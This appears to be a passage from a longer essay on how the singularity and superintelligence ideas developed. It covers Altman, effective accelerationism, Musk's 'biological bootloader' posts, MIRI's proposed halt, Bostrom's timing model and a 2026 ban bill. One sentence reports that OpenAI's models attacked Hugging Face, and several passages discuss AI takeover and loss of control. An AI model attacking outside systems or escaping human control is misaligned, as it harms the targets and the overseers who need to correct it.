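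Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute criticized a different part of the essay, Amodei's proposal that a coalition of democracies get ahead in powerful AI and use its lead to shape the world. Tegmark replied that no country wins a race to build a machine nobody can control. He was objecting to how Amodei proposed to reach the cures, so he did not need to dispute that AI could produce them.

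Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the older vocabulary openly. He began his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" with the claim that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He expected AI systems that could find new insights to arrive in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the real world to arrive in 2027. He called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and he described exponential progress as vertical when looking ahead and flat when looking back. The essay mixes the three schools that Yudkowsky had tried to separate in 2007. Two of these ideas conflict, because progress smooth enough to forecast year by year leaves no event horizon that hides the future.

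Altman's singularity is gentle because people get used to each change before the next arrives. He expected many people to live much as before, while some would "plug in" to computers. He wrote that the industry should solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems reliably act on what people want) before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not explain what would happen if superintelligence was ready before the problem was solved.

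In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said that he had been waiting for this all his life and that it would be "hugely positive". The podcast appeared days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. ABC News took the singularity to mean the point at which AI can improve itself, which is closer to Good's intelligence explosion than to Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines.

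### Effective accelerationism and the bootloader

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022. Its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as "Beff Jezos". He and his co-founders argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour systems that capture and use more and more energy, that intelligence helps them do so, and that people should speed up technology instead of trying to control it. They declared "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and contrasted this with transhumanism, which they understood as an attempt to preserve and improve human beings.

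They argue from what physics favours to what people ought to want. But even if the universe tends towards greater use of energy, that is no reason to help it along, just as the certainty of death is no reason to die sooner. The investor Marc Andreessen gave a more practical argument in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He wrote that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and he listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies. But if AI might also kill everyone, that risk has to be weighed against the lives it could save.

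A later interview shows that an estimate of doom can depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, the podcaster Liron Shapira spoke in 2026 to Prakash Narayanan, who used to put "e/acc" in his online profile. Narayanan expected AI to start improving itself within a year. He gave a 5 per cent chance that by 2050 people would have discarded every human body and moved to silicon, but put the chance of doom at "literally zero". The two figures are consistent only if people survive the move. Someone who thinks that a copied mind is not the same person would have to put the chance that everyone dies at 5 per cent or more. Narayanan also argued that many AIs competing in a market would keep any one of them from taking over. Competition may stop a single AI, but it does not protect people from competing AIs that have no use for humans.

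Elon Musk had warned about AI for years. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, he tweeted in August 2014 that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer by loading the operating system and then handing over control. Altman used the same image in his 2017 blog post "The Merge", which suggested that humanity could either serve as a bootloader and fade away or merge with its machines.

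On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported that he had recast his old warning but still talked about AI's dangers.

Many people took the post as a wish for machines to replace humanity. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collected some of the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, called it terrifying that the world's richest man was ready to replace people with machines, and credited Torres with having warned of this. Miller, who had used the word "bootloader" against the industry a year earlier, wrote that Musk's endgame was now clear. Dean Ball of OpenAI asked one of Musk's defenders whether he agreed that people were building a successor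 species.

A bootloader has nothing left to do once the operating system is running, so Musk's metaphor leaves people without a purpose in the future he describes. He did not write that people should die out, and one sentence is not enough to tell whether he expects them to travel with the machines. In 2014 he treated this loss of purpose as something to fear.

Peter Thiel, an early donor to the Singularity Institute, also hesitated when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) describes the interview, in which Thiel said yes after a long pause and a second question from the columnist Ross Douthat. Thiel then said that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. He may have hesitated only because he wasn't sure whether people changed that much would still count as human, a question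 transhumanists had been arguing about since the 1990s.

### Superintelligence becomes an official term

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications and other non-binding documents. According to Newsbeast's *«Δεν είναι καλή ιδέα να βασανίζεις μια υπερνοημοσύνη, μπορεί να εκδικηθεί»* (2026), he also asked his science adviser to propose a federal definition of the term, so agencies had to use it before it was defined. Musk welcomed the change. Bostrom had used the word only for machines far beyond people in nearly every field, but under Trump's order agencies would apply it to the AI systems of 2026.

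On 22 November Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived, adding, "Welcome to the Singularity." El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports that he was responding to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Two days earlier, Alpöge had announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours.

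A correct proof would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would show superhuman ability in only one domain, and a person had worked on it too. LeCun's examples are stronger evidence against the claim that machines exceed people in virtually everything than against the argument for AI risk, because a machine that cannot drive might still be very good at hacking, planning and persuasion.

In the same week, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* notes that Alpöge's proof was still unverified. Wang rejected any "handover" of society to AI and wanted a future in which all humans have more power over their lives, which conflicts with Musk's bootloader idea. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, replied that Wang had not said Meta would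 slow down or governments should intervene. Fithian said the obvious step was to stop training new frontier models immediately.

### What the founders want now

In a strategy update explaining its change of course in 2023, MIRI proposed an international agreement to halt progress towards machines more intelligent than people until humanity understands them far better. By 2025 it had drafted such an agreement. MIRI wrote in a footnote to the update that it would consider it "an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed artificial superintelligence".

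Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the case for a halt to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, but only for superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding. Their argument doesn't require readers to want posthumans. But according to a footnote in MIRI's update, both men think people should not attempt to align superintelligence at their present level of ability. During the halt, they would first enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading, and then let "smarter (trans)humans" solve the problem.

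Yudkowsky and Soares, then, oppose AI now and hope for a posthuman future later, and enhancing people has become part of the safety plan. Vinge had hoped that amplified humans would be safer than machines, but he came to doubt it. The plan also affects how long a halt would have to last. One reader of MIRI's update objected that uploading was many decades away, and that even breeding more intelligent people by embryo selection would take a century or two. If so, nearly everyone who voted for the halt would die before it ended. Another reader suggested that people accept their limits and deliberately let technology stagnate, a conclusion that MIRI avoids.

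Bostrom has moved in the other direction. The posthuman future that he mostly set aside in *Superintelligence* is the main subject of *Deep Utopia*, which he published a few weeks before Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. He assumes that superintelligence has arrived safely and asks what would make life worth living once machines can do everything better than people. People would give up work, but a bigger change is that they might have no reason to exercise or study, because technology could give them the results directly. They could also redesign their own minds so that they were never bored. He thinks pleasure, rich experience and activities chosen for their own sake could still make such lives very good.

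In 2026 he asked when people should build superintelligence if they care only about those already alive. In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence", he compared it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will die of something without better medicine. Suppose that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would end ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy whenever

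(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *p* below about 97 per cent.

This does not mean that people should build it at once, because a delay may make it safer. In many versions of Bostrom's model, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He presents this as the result of one moral perspective, not as his final judgement.

The calculation depends heavily on the transhumanist hope of a very long life. If superintelligence would add only twenty years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 per cent to 33 per cent. For someone who expects no extra years, no risk of death is acceptable on these grounds. When Bostrom counts only people now alive, this hope favours developing superintelligence sooner, whereas in "Astronomical Waste" he had favoured patience because of his hopes for the distant future.

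Some AI risk advocates object that the founders never asked for anyone else's consent. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, said in October 2026 that Yudkowsky had tried to "usurp the entire world by making the singularity" and had never considered whether that was acceptable. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Shapira defended him by citing Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the plan for a superintelligence to do what people would want if they knew more. But predicting what people would agree to is different from getting their agreement, and under that plan the superintelligence would already be running when it made the prediction.

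The writer Scott Alexander set off a similar dispute that month with an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker. Alexander wanted scientists to have time to solve the alignment problem, but he warned that banning superintelligence forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres takes this as proof that Alexander considers a future without superintelligence unacceptable. Another critic, Will Solfiac, was shocked that so many people in AI safety would rather hand the future to a benevolent AI than let human progress continue without one.

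By then, American politicians had written both positions into one bill. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, it would pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and it would prohibit superintelligence. Yudkowsky, Elmore and Hawley could all support parts of the bill, but if the ban has no end date, only those who never want a superintelligence would want to keep it.
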